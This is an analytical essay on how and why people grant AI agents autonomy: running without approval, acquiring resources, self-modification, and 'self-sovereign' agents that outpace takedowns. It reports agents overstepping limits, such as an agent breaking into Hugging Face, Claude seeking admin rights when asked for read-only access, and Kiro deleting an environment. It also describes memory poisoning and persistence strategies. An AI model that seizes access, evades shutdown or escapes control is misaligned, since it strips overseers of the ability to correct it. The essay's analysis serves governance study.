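# Whether and why people deliberately give AI agents autonomy over compute and self-modification

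## What counts as deliberately giving an agent autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions as well as answer questions. The model reads a task, calls a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page, receives the result, and repeats until it finishes or somebody stops it. Usually a person or company starts the agent, sets its goal, pays for it and can switch it off. Some people deliberately give agents more autonomy than this by letting them work overnight without asking permission, giving them money, or allowing them to rent servers, copy themselves, or rewrite their own instructions and code.

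It is hard to establish how often people deliberately give AI agents autonomy, and why, partly because the word "agent" has several meanings. Computer scientists have used it in different ways since the 1970s, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which the language model directs its own processes and tool use. Both definitions assume some independence, which makes them awkward to use in measuring it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of usage records, instead counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. An agent under this definition may have a great deal of freedom or almost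 none.

### What an agent runs on, and who pays

A language model runs only when it is called, so each turn of the loop is a new request that somebody pays for, either by paying a model provider per call or by running a model on their own hardware. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that holds the loop, the tools, the memory and the instructions. It needs a machine, which may be a laptop or a rented server. Processors, servers and paid model calls make up the agent's compute. An agent that acts beyond its own machine also needs accounts, such as a login to a code repository, an email address, a cloud credential and a way to pay.

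Normally one party supplies everything an agent needs to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls that party the sponsor and notes that stopping such an agent is trivial, by shutting down the process or revoking its credentials. A model provider can also close the account, a cloud host can suspend the server and a website can ban the login, whatever the sponsor wants. Cloud companies have begun to offer more precise controls. In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) had just previewed separate identities for individual agents and dollar limits on model spending, according to *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026), a trade-news article. With separate identities, an administrator should be able to cut off one agent without cutting off the engineer whose login it would otherwise use.

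### Three powers that go by the name of autonomy

The most familiar power is running without approval. Many agents show a permission prompt before they act, but under an auto-approve setting they act without asking the user each time. A second power is acquiring resources, which means getting money, compute or accounts beyond those the agent's sponsor gave it, for example by selling work and renting a second server with the proceeds. A third is self-modification, which has three levels of depth.

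- Instructions or memory. An agent that has twice failed to start a test database adds a line about it to its instruction file, and reads that line at the start of every later session. A person can open the file and delete the line.
- Scaffold code. An agent rewrites its own loop so that failed model calls repeat automatically, or builds itself a new tool. With the same access it could delete the code that shows permission prompts, so a grant at this depth can bring the power to run without approval along with it.
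- The training of a successor. An agent writes the training examples, or the code that scores answers, for the next version of the model. The change ends up in the model's numerical weights, where nobody can read it as they would a text file, and undoing it means returning to the older model or training again.

A person can grant any of these and withhold the rest. For example, one agent may work unsupervised all night but have a fixed budget and instructions it cannot edit, while another rewrites its memory daily but needs a human to approve every command.

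An agent's autonomy is separate from its ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates its agents on one scale for what they can technically do and on another for what the company allows, and how it held a highly capable data-engineering agent to a lower level of permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows how a designer can make the same separation. It keeps an example agent's abilities and the user's request constant and varies only the user's role, from an operator who manages the steps to an observer with little more than an emergency stop. Because ability alone doesn't determine autonomy, people can decide deliberately how much to give an agent. Giving it more also means giving up some control, since an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction or oversight becomes rarer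 or weaker, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025).

### Grant, default and taking

An agent can gain a power in three ways. In a deliberate grant, a person knowingly gives it. A power can also arrive by default or habit, as when a product ships with a setting switched on or somebody lends an agent their login without thinking about everything it gives access to. Finally, an agent can take a power unasked, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a milder attempt. Somebody at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to take a cloud role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

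Only a deliberate grant is evidence about whether people want agents to have autonomy. When an agent takes autonomy it wasn't given, that is evidence about the agent and its safeguards, and the people around it may have wanted the opposite. A default setting usually reflects what the vendor wanted, and shows very little about what users want when they leave it unchanged.

From outside, though, a default looks the same as a deliberate grant of autonomy, because in both cases the agent runs and nobody objects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the old standard setting asked for approval of every file write and every command. Users could avoid the prompts by starting the program with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations. Anyone who types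 that flag has chosen to remove the prompts. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, and the user no longer approves actions one by one. Since that date, a session without prompts has not been proof that anybody chose to remove them.

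Even when users explicitly approve an agent's action, they may not have made a deliberate choice. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and it takes the gap as a sign of reflexive clicking. The company was justifying a product change at the time, but a trial it paid for also suggests that people approve prompts reflexively. Researchers placed one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it, though the testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Many users had also written rules that let any Python program run without a prompt, and a Python program can do nearly anything on a machine. Someone who writes such a rule wants to stop being asked about Python, but it is much less clear whether they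 also mean to give the agent control of the machine.

The same confusion can occur inside a large company. In December 2025 an AWS cost-tracking service went down for 13 hours. Financial Times sources, cited in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the company blamed a "misconfigured role".

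Both accounts could be true, because one concerns the agent's freedom to act without approval and the other concerns its access. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, which sounds like a deliberate grant of autonomy. The agent's broad access looks more like a default. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions, which Amazon said were broader than expected. One incident can therefore combine a deliberate grant of one power with a default in another, so it would be wrong to classify the whole incident as either.

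### Whether the person can take it back

A grant is revocable if the person can still withdraw it, for example by stopping the server or cancelling a key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that joins the two technologies, traces much confusion on this point to two senses of "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous agent acts on its own perception and learning instead of strictly following pre-programmed rules, which the survey calls intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a program autonomous when outsiders cannot tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Today's agents have plenty of intelligence autonomy but need not have any execution autonomy, since an administrator can turn off the servers they run on.

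People most often confuse automation with autonomy when they discuss crypto wallets. A crypto wallet is a secret key that controls digital money, and any person or program with the key can spend that money. Some vendors claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues respond that it only automates payment, which conventional financial systems can also do, and that the operator can still switch the agent off.

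An agent with autonomy in both senses would come close to what Qu and colleagues call a self-sovereign agent, one that sustains its own operation with resources it acquires itself, without continuing human participation. They require four properties:

- operational independence: it performs tasks without real-time human oversight;
- resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough to keep going without a fixed human sponsor;
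- persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself across different hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

Operational independence, resource autonomy and adaptive capability correspond roughly to the three powers above. The match is weakest for self-modification, because Qu and colleagues discuss changes to memory, prompts, tools and code, but not an agent that trains its successor. They also assume that the agent does not change its top-level goal. Persistence is the property that makes the agent's autonomy impossible to revoke.

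They arrange the properties in four levels. A Level 1 agent can carry out long tasks with tools but depends on its sponsor's accounts, compute and means of payment. At Level 2 it controls its own funds and earns at least what it costs to run, yet it still sits on one host or behind one account that requires somebody's identity, and closing that disables the agent however full its wallet is. At Level 3 it can rent new servers, transfer its keys and memory to them and carry on there. Shutdown then becomes a race, which the agent's line of copies survives as long as new copies start faster than other people take them down:

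$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Level 4 adds self-modification with testing and monitoring, so the agent can adapt to bans, new platform rules and the loss of profits. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed.

The levels describe a route that agents might take, but they are less useful for classifying what people have granted, because people do not grant powers in that order. For example, a hobbyist's agent that rewrites its own memory every evening on a prepaid server has a little of Level 4's adaptive capability but none of Level 2's income. The scheme's four properties, considered one at a time, are more useful than the levels.

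Whether a developer can revoke an agent's autonomy can depend on details such as who holds its money and keys. Qu and colleagues note that if all copies of an agent draw on one wallet that the developer set up, the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the money. The developer gives up that option by letting each copy hold its own wallet. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter, can take away more of the developer's control. An agent can generate its keys inside it, so the person who launched the agent never holds them. The machine's owner can still shut the machine down, so sealed keys make an agent hard to stop only if it can also restart somewhere else.

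Control can also lapse without anyone deciding to give it up. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an owner who dies or loses the keys while the agent keeps trading on a blockchain, where nothing registers the change. The agent freezes if its wallet runs out of funds, and anyone who adds more, even decades later, restarts it. The paper is speculative design based on a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it is not evidence that any agent has outlived its owner. The scenario still shows how a person can knowingly grant a power they are fully able to withdraw, and later lose the means to withdraw it.

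### One coding agent, classified

Suppose a developer leaves a coding agent running on a rented server over a weekend with auto-approve on. She has given it her cloud login so that it can deploy code. The agent can also edit its own instruction file, because the product lets it write to that folder. On Saturday the tests run slowly, so the agent rents a second server through her login and adds a line to the file telling later sessions to use it. It then finds a colleague's access key in an old log and uses the key to open a database.

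| What the agent does | Power | Origin | Can she take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs commands without asking | Running without approval | Deliberate grant: she switched on auto-approve | Yes, by changing the setting or stopping the server |
| Rents a second server | Acquiring resources | Default: she never checked what else her login allowed | Yes, by cancelling the login, though she must also find the second server and stop it |
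| Edits its instruction file | Self-modification, at the depth of instructions | Default, unless she told the agent to keep notes there | Yes, by restoring the old file and locking the folder |
| Uses the colleague's key | Acquiring resources | Taking | Not alone: the colleague or an administrator must cancel the key |

In Qu and colleagues' terms, this is still a Level 1 agent, even with the second server, because the developer's account pays for everything. The table makes the origins look fixed, but they can change. If she notices the second server on Monday and lets the agent keep renting machines, the default has become a deliberate grant, though the server's records would look the same.

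Withdrawing a power also does not undo what the agent did with it. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's commit to a source-control repository as reversible and a command to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. The developer can restore her instruction file, but if the agent copied the database somewhere public, cancelling the key will not make the data private again.

### What the evidence can show about intention

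Server logs do not show what anyone intended, and the other sources have gaps too. Arguments are the weakest evidence of intention. Qu and colleagues reason that developers could earn more from agents that no single platform can disrupt, which shows that such a motive would make sense but not that a given developer has it.

Only interviews and surveys record the reasons people give. But people tend to describe themselves favorably, some are selling what they describe, and their attitudes and conduct can differ even within a single questionnaire. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In it, 96% did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked such code before committing it. Many of them evidently let code through without being confident in it.

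Usage records cover far more people than interviews do, and those people have no interviewer to impress. The records show which setting was on but not why. In Anthropic's data, newer Claude Code users used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions and the most experienced in over 40%. Those figures date from when manual approval was the default, so they are better evidence of choice than any figures from after August 2026. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so their higher auto-approve rate doesn't mean they had stopped watching. Anthropic cannot see whether a human later reviews the work of agents that other companies build on its models, and it cannot always tell whether those agents' actions are real or simulated.

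Company documents come closest to a declared intention, and they are dated and attributed, but companies write them for an audience. Anthropic published its comparison of auto mode with human reviewers in the same post that announced auto mode as the default, and Amazon's statement on Kiro was a reply to bad press. This doesn't make the contents false, but a company's stated policy may differ from what its engineers do day to day.

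A researcher who gives an agent a budget in a trial does so deliberately, but in order to see what happens. A trial is therefore good evidence about the consequences, but poor evidence that people would do the same with their own money.

Case reports give the most detail about a single grant of autonomy, sometimes including the person's own explanation. They become public mostly because something went badly wrong or produced a large gain, and the explanation usually comes afterwards. People are tempted to call the agent's access a misconfiguration after an outage and a deliberate choice after a gain. Settings and logs from before the event are better evidence than these explanations, but outsiders seldom get them. Amazon wrote a postmortem of the December outage but posted it internally, according to The Decoder.

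## Arguments that people will or will not grant it

Writers were arguing about whether people would give AI systems autonomy well before language-model agents existed. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a "tool". In his sense, a tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries the action out itself. If tools were nearly as useful as agents, people would have little reason to let AI act without their approval.

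### The case that incentives favour autonomy

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose. His economic argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want results, such as arriving at their destination, and want advice only as a means to them.
2. A person who must approve each action slows the system down, and as the AI improves, that person causes a growing share of the delay and the errors.
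3. Users who remove the person will therefore outcompete users who don't.
4. So people will tend to choose agents over tools, unless the agents are considerably worse.

If approvals take the same time as before, they make up a larger share of a job's time as agents get faster. In an invented example, a job takes 60 minutes, with 54 for the agent's work and 6 for a person's approvals. Removing the approvals saves a tenth of the time. If a better model does the agent's share ten times faster, the job takes 11.4 minutes and approvals are more than half of it. Removing them then more than doubles the output.

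Branwen supports the claim about errors with examples such as "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, the humans chose most of the moves. By about 2007, he writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human had made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a misclick.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and test its own actions learns more. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, first learned from human games but became superhuman by playing against itself. This may well be right, but it is mainly a reason to let a system act while it is learning. A company can train a system this way and still sell a product that needs human approval before it acts.

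He concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. That pressure is mostly to grant one of the three powers, running without approval. High-frequency trading is one of his main examples, and a trading firm can let its program place orders without approval while capping its losses and keeping an off switch. The firm's need for speed is no reason to let the program find its own money or to make the grant irrevocable.

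Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses incentives as one premise in a longer argument about catastrophe. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as research or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with more power. His case for the premise is:

1. Many valuable tasks, such as running a business or designing experiments, seem to need planning and this kind of understanding.
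2. Training a general planner may be the cheapest way to automate many other tasks too.
3. Planning may emerge in sophisticated systems even if their designers don't want it.
4. So once such systems are feasible, there will be strong incentives to build them.

Carlsmith gave the conclusion an 80% probability, assuming that such systems become feasible by 2070. Most of his doubt came from the possibility that planning isn't needed as often as it seems. He thinks people have often been wrong to predict that an AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task.

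Carlsmith's conclusion is weaker evidence than it sounds that people will deliberately grant AI agents autonomy. He uses "incentive" broadly enough that, if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, people have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for safe ones. Only the first of his three reasons, the one he gives most weight, involves people wanting an agent for what it can do. The other two could produce agents nobody asked for. He also points out that planning is useful in systems that only advise people, so a company could have every incentive he describes and still require approval for each action. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more directly that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

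Competition between firms could push them further than users' wishes would. Carlsmith's version of this argument can be put in four steps:

1. Work on safety takes time and money that a company could spend on making its systems more capable.
2. Being ahead of rivals is valuable.
3. When one company takes more risk to get ahead, the others must take more risk as well or fall behind.
4. So cautious companies end up accepting risks that they would have refused without the competition.

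Carlsmith himself doubts that this always happens. He notes that drug companies also compete to be first but don't race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces stop them. He also cites human cloning, which people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons, and nuclear power, which countries such as the US cut back after accidents.

The evidence on AI agents is limited and mixed. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reported that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. By April 2026, Qu and colleagues were citing new payment frameworks, including one from Google, as examples of how software might pay for things without human involvement. The companies' restraint looks temporary, although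 these frameworks don't show how many people let an agent spend unsupervised.

### A rule for one person's decision

Pressure only matters if it changes what somebody decides. A simple rule is that a person grants autonomy when the value of the attention saved exceeds the expected loss that falls on that person:

$$V > s \times p \times H$$

Here $V$ is the value of the attention saved, $p$ is the extra probability of a serious accident when nobody approves the agent's actions, $H$ is the total harm the accident would do, and $s$ is the share of that harm that falls on the person deciding.

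Suppose a developer spends five hours a month approving her agent's actions and values her time at $60 an hour, so $V$ is $300 a month. Suppose also that switching off approval adds a 1% chance of a serious accident each month. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

| Total harm from an accident | Share she bears | Her expected monthly loss | Others' expected monthly loss | Her choice |
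|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100% | $200 | $0 | Grants autonomy |
| $100,000 | 100% | $1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| $100,000 | 10% | $100 | $900 | Grants autonomy |

The accident is equally likely and equally bad in the last two rows. She refuses when the whole loss is hers but accepts when most of it falls on others, such as her customers. In the last case, she gains a net $200 a month while other people lose $900, so the grant does $700 more harm than good overall. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where the emitter gets the benefit and nearly everyone else shares the harm.

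Liability works by increasing the share of the harm she bears. In the last row, she would refuse once she expected to pay for more than 30% of the harm. But she can't pay more than she has. If everything she owns is worth $15,000, her expected loss is never above $150 a month, so she grants autonomy however much a court might order her to pay. Liability also deters her only if she thinks somebody could trace the agent to her.

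The extra probability $p$ depends on how good her approvals were. Most testers in the Anthropic-funded trial failed to refuse the dangerous command. Someone who approves almost everything already has little protection, which is the real problem, and loses little more by switching the prompts off. The rule may therefore favour granting autonomy even when the agent is quite dangerous.

Her decision also depends on the probability she believes, which may be wrong. In the second row, she would grant autonomy if she thought the extra risk was below 0.3%. If thousands of developers make their own estimates, the ones who grant autonomy will tend to be those who underestimated the risk. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

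Competition adds to $V$ whatever she would lose to less careful rivals by refusing. Any other benefit, such as fame or the satisfaction of an experiment, also adds to $V$. Few people do this calculation explicitly, and the rule is useful mainly for seeing which changes would alter their decision.

### The case that people will hold back

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that advanced AI could consist of many services, and objects to the habit of picturing it as a single rational agent. LessWrong's glossary entry *AI Services* defines a service in his sense as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". He argues that customers mostly want particular tasks done, that bounded services can do those tasks, and that enough services together amount to general intelligence, so nobody would need an agent with open-ended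 goals to get the benefits of advanced AI. His later restatement, which covers language models, includes AI research and development among the services.

In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler called agents useful products, but not central ones, so the popularity of coding agents doesn't refute him. A coding agent that has until Friday and $50 to fix a bug is close to a bounded service, even if nobody approves its commands. His argument has more force against self-sovereign agents, which by definition have no fixed budget or end date.

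Combining separate AI services can also recreate the kind of agent that separating them was meant to avoid. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with several systems: one proposes plans, another predicts how much they would earn, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together these systems run the company, though none of them has that goal. People could perform some of the steps, including the oversight, which Carlsmith thinks might be a useful check. But he also expects pressure to automate those steps as the humans become the slowest part of the process. Branwen makes the same point about delay.

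Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that people should hold back from giving agents full autonomy, not that they will. They examined how increasing autonomy affects the values that people hope agents will serve, such as efficiency, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks grow as users give up more control, that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking revealed the error. The people checking that alarm had other warning systems to consult, but someone looking at an agent's permission prompt often has nothing to check it against.

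How much the paper's conclusion rules out depends on what counts as full autonomy. The paper defines it as writing and executing code beyond predefined constraints, but the top level of its five-level scale covers any model that creates and executes new code. Most coding agents would reach that level, but one confined to a locked-down test machine wouldn't meet the stricter definition. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit also needs qualifying, because the paper's own analysis finds that agents can become more helpful as autonomy increases, and more efficient if they are accurate. The claim is more plausible if it covers only the last step, from a system with some human control to one with none.

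Owners also have a selfish reason to limit an agent's autonomy. An owner who can't stop an agent can't correct its mistakes, redirect it to better work or make it hand over its earnings. So even an owner who stops approving every action in order to make more profit has good reason to keep the ability to intervene.

### Whether the replies to these objections succeed

Qu and colleagues anticipate this last objection and reply with the argument, mentioned earlier, that an agent no single platform can disrupt should earn its developer more.

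This shows why a developer would want independence from platforms, but not why she would want the agent to be independent of her. She could run it on five cloud services and keep all the keys. Qu and colleagues nearly concede this when they discuss how an agent's copies might share money with their developer. In one design, each copy keeps a private wallet for its own costs and pays part of any surplus into a wallet it shares with the developer. They expect this design, or a single shared wallet, to appear earlier than fully independent copies because both pay the developer. Fully independent copies would pay her nothing, so profit can't be her motive for creating them.

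They also reply that some developers don't want profit, and compare self-sovereign agents to Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free-software project, which all began as experiments. The comparison makes it believable that someone would release such an agent without expecting profit. But those projects grew because many people chose to run them, while a self-sovereign agent has to pay for its own compute. An agent released out of curiosity may stop when its money runs out.

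Qu and colleagues answer the objection that cloud providers, platforms or governments will stop such agents by arguing that an agent can spread across providers and countries and hold its own crypto wallet. They write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is true, but they thereby concede that control affects how often people will grant such autonomy. If providers make it expensive and troublesome to run an agent that nobody is responsible for, fewer people will do it. Their own proposals, which include monitoring for unusual purchases of computing and adding costs for fully automated participants, also assume that such control has some effect.

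Qu and colleagues reply that liability depends on an identifiable owner, whereas a self-sovereign agent may keep running after its owner has lost control or disappeared. They add that people who act from ideology, malice or a wish to experiment may not care about legal risk. The first point is mistaken about timing, because the developer decides before the launch, when she still controls the agent. What matters to her then is whether anyone could later connect the launch to her. At present the law generally holds developers, deployers or operators responsible for what software does. Qu and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge let a product-liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. A developer with a company and a reputation has good reason to take this risk seriously.

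The second part of the reply is stronger, since liability has little effect on people who are anonymous, have nothing to lose or don't mind losing what they have. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, two partly self-sovereign projects that people launched despite any legal risk. The law hadn't stopped these experiments, but they don't show what it would do after a serious accident.

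The law could also weaken deterrence. If people could sue an agent as though it were a company, developers might use the agent to avoid liability themselves. Qu and colleagues suggest letting authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping the people who enable or profit from it liable. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would require agents to carry persistent identifiers, many of them tied to a human user. Under the decision rule, both proposals would raise the share of the harm the developer expects to bear. Ball says the necessary identity system is nowhere near existing, and he thinks no regulation will entirely prevent self-sovereign agents. He also warns that a complete ban would push even harmless ones towards crime.

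Qu and colleagues make a good case that somebody will eventually try to launch a self-sovereign agent, but not that many people will. If enough people are able to launch one, somebody probably will, even if almost everyone declines. For example, if 10,000 people could launch such an agent and each independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one launch would be above 99.99%, but the expected number of launches would be only ten. The 10,000 and 0.1% figures are invented, and real decisions aren't independent, since one public disaster could discourage everybody at once.

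Qu and colleagues argue that rare agents could still matter, as early malware did, because an agent that copies itself can have effects out of proportion to its numbers. That may be true, but it concerns the effects of granting autonomy and is not evidence of how many people want to grant it.

### The motives the arguments predict

In Branwen's argument, the motive is to save labour. This should be the most common motive, because almost anyone who uses an agent for work has it. Carlsmith lists profit, prestige, the thrill of scientific progress and keeping up with competitors as reasons to deploy a risky system. He also lists power and solving social problems, which matter more to governments and large laboratories than to someone renting a server.

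Some people may grant agents autonomy for ideological reasons, such as a belief that software should be free of companies and states. Ball says he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. His account is second-hand and describes plans rather than launches, but lost profit would not discourage people with these motives.

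A person may also give up control to make a promise more credible. Investors have more reason to believe her promise that an agent will trade only by published rules if she cannot change the rules or take the money. This is the only motive for which irrevocability itself is useful. Criminals may also value an agent that commits an offence without their direct involvement.

| Motive | Powers it gives a reason to grant | Reason to keep the ability to stop the agent? | What would fit it |
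|---|---|---|---|
| Saved labour | Running without approval | Yes, because errors cost the user time | Unapproved work on ordinary tasks, with limited access |
| Profit | Running without approval, acquiring resources | Yes, because the owner wants the earnings | The owner holds the wallet or takes a share |
| Attention | Whichever makes the best story | Mixed: an unstoppable agent is a better story but a bigger liability | Publicity from the start, and loss of interest when the audience leaves |
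| Curiosity | Any, especially self-modification | Usually, because the experimenter may want to stop or repeat the test | Records, published results, a planned end |
| Ideology | Acquiring resources, control of its own keys | Often not | Principles stated before launch, and acceptance of losses |
| Binding oneself | Control of its own money and keys | No | Proof that outsiders can check that the owner has no access |
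| Crime | Whichever hides the person responsible | Only if it doesn't reveal who they are | Concealed ownership |

People can have several of these motives for granting an agent autonomy, and they will usually mention the most respectable one. What they keep for themselves is often better evidence of their motives. For example, a developer who announces that her agent is free but holds the only key to its wallet is acting as someone interested in profit or attention would.

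## What builders, workers and researchers say

Of the predicted motives, only binding oneself requires a builder to give up control for good. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) identifies it as the main motive among people who launch agents on blockchains. The paper draws on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each with thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents, mostly developers or founders and a few researchers or managers. It also draws on transcripts of ten public recordings, eight from a 2025 Ethereum conference and two that interviewees recommended. Speakers in the recordings included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Shaw Walters, a co-founder of ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building these agents.

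### Giving up the keys in order to be trusted

The builders' reasoning starts from a familiar fraud, in which someone creates a crypto token, persuades other people to buy it, then sells their own holding at the top ("dumping") or empties the shared wallet. One developer said people trust an agent because its private keys are "held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Another asked how depositors can know that an agent's builder hasn't left a back door. His answer was to run the agent in a trusted execution environment and prove each decision cryptographically. Others distrusted companies in general, and wanted an agent that no single organisation could edit.

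This is a commitment device, though Hu and colleagues don't use the term. The builder gives up the power to take the money so that strangers will trust her agent with it. Investors can't see that the wallet key never left the sealed part of the processor, so the processor issues a proof, called an attestation, that the code running inside matches the code the builder published. Anyone can check the proof.

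Suppose an investor can put in $1,000 and expects $1,200 back, or nothing if the money disappears. On average he gains only if the chance of losing it is below one in six. If he thinks an unknown builder has a 40% chance of running off with the money, he stays out. Sealed keys can remove that risk. But he should still stay out if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the agent will lose the money by itself, through a bad decision or because somebody tricks it. The builder has replaced doubts about her honesty with doubts about the model. (The numbers are invented.)

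An attestation proves which code is running but not that the model will decide well, so it doesn't help with the second kind of doubt. The commitment also covers only what the agent holds, so a builder who keeps many of the agent's tokens in her own wallet can still dump them.

Interviewees mentioned other benefits that don't require anyone to give up control permanently. The creator of a blockchain social app said an agent keeps carrying out a policy while people come and go, and nobody has to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. An agent with an off switch would save the same labour. The same person valued being able to see every vote and payment on the blockchain, which requires public records but not sealed keys.

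### The doubts, and the control that builders keep

One of the participants' many doubts concerned "memory poisoning", in which outsiders plant false information that an agent stores and later acts on. A developer described an attack on Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that issue their own tokens. Attackers filled one agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. Sealing the agent's code had prevented the builder from tampering with it, but the agent still read whatever strangers wrote.

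Participants also doubted whether anyone could stop an agent that misbehaved. One developer said it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside a sealed environment unless somebody builds it in deliberately, and also difficult to prove a stopped agent won't start again. On the social app, agents posted material that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete it. Another participant compared the situation to putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database.

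Participants also worried that nobody can punish an agent. Someone who trusts a human fund manager relies partly on what the manager would lose by stealing, such as her career or her freedom. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, so legal responsibility falls on people. One developer thought his team remained legally responsible for what its agent did because the team controlled whether the agent kept running, even though somebody else had launched a coin connected with it.

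In practice, builders keep more control than their ideal suggests. The clearest case is a developer whose agent ran entirely in a sealed environment, with email and Twitter accounts he couldn't open, but who said in the same interview that he needed "ultimate control over everything running inside the agent". He described a system in which a single key, several people's signatures or the rules of a blockchain organisation would govern updates. His team also gave Spore.fun a kill switch, so the server stopped running any agent whose market value fell for two weeks. Another participant proposed human "counselors" who could veto risky actions. A game developer pointed out that most agents stop working once somebody cuts off their data feeds or access to a model.

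Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose because it keeps a human in control. This seems too strong. Investors fear that the builder will take their money, and a kill switch doesn't by itself let the builder do that. An automatic rule for stopping the agent, published in advance like Spore.fun's, could leave the promise to investors intact, although stopping the agent might freeze everyone's funds. A single update key is much worse, because whoever holds it can change the code to send themselves the money. If updates need several signatures, investors only have to trust that the signatories won't collude.

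So a builder can make a credible promise not to steal without creating an agent that nobody can stop. Wanting to make that promise explains why builders give agents control of the money, but it is a much weaker reason to give up the ability to shut them down.

### How far to believe the builders

Hu and colleagues interviewed only thirteen people, whom they found by emailing known developers and asking interviewees for referrals. They acknowledge that this tends to bring in people with similar backgrounds. All the interviewees came from or studied the blockchain world, where distrust of central authority is close to a founding belief. A hobbyist who leaves an agent running on a home computer might give quite different reasons. Hu and colleagues don't report how many participants named trust as their motive.

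Five of the thirteen worked for or had founded companies that supply decentralised infrastructure, including the kind of computing these agents run on. Any of them who says that sealed hardware is the only cure for mistrust may sincerely believe it, but is also promoting their own business.

The questions may have influenced the answers too. The interview guide included questions about what role trust and privacy played in the decision to deploy an agent and why "self-sovereignty" mattered to the interviewee, but none directly about how much money the builder had made or hoped to make. Participants did talk about money and attention, but mostly as things that happened around the agents. One manager said crypto users treat money they put into an agent as a game token they don't mind losing. A founder warned that crypto turns everything into a market. Given these remarks, profit and publicity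 probably mattered more to the builders than their own explanations suggest.

Finally, people gave these reasons after they had launched their agents and found problems they hadn't expected. The interviews are good evidence that some builders understand and value the commitment motive, but they can't show how many had it before the launch.

### Researchers who expect companies to remove the humans

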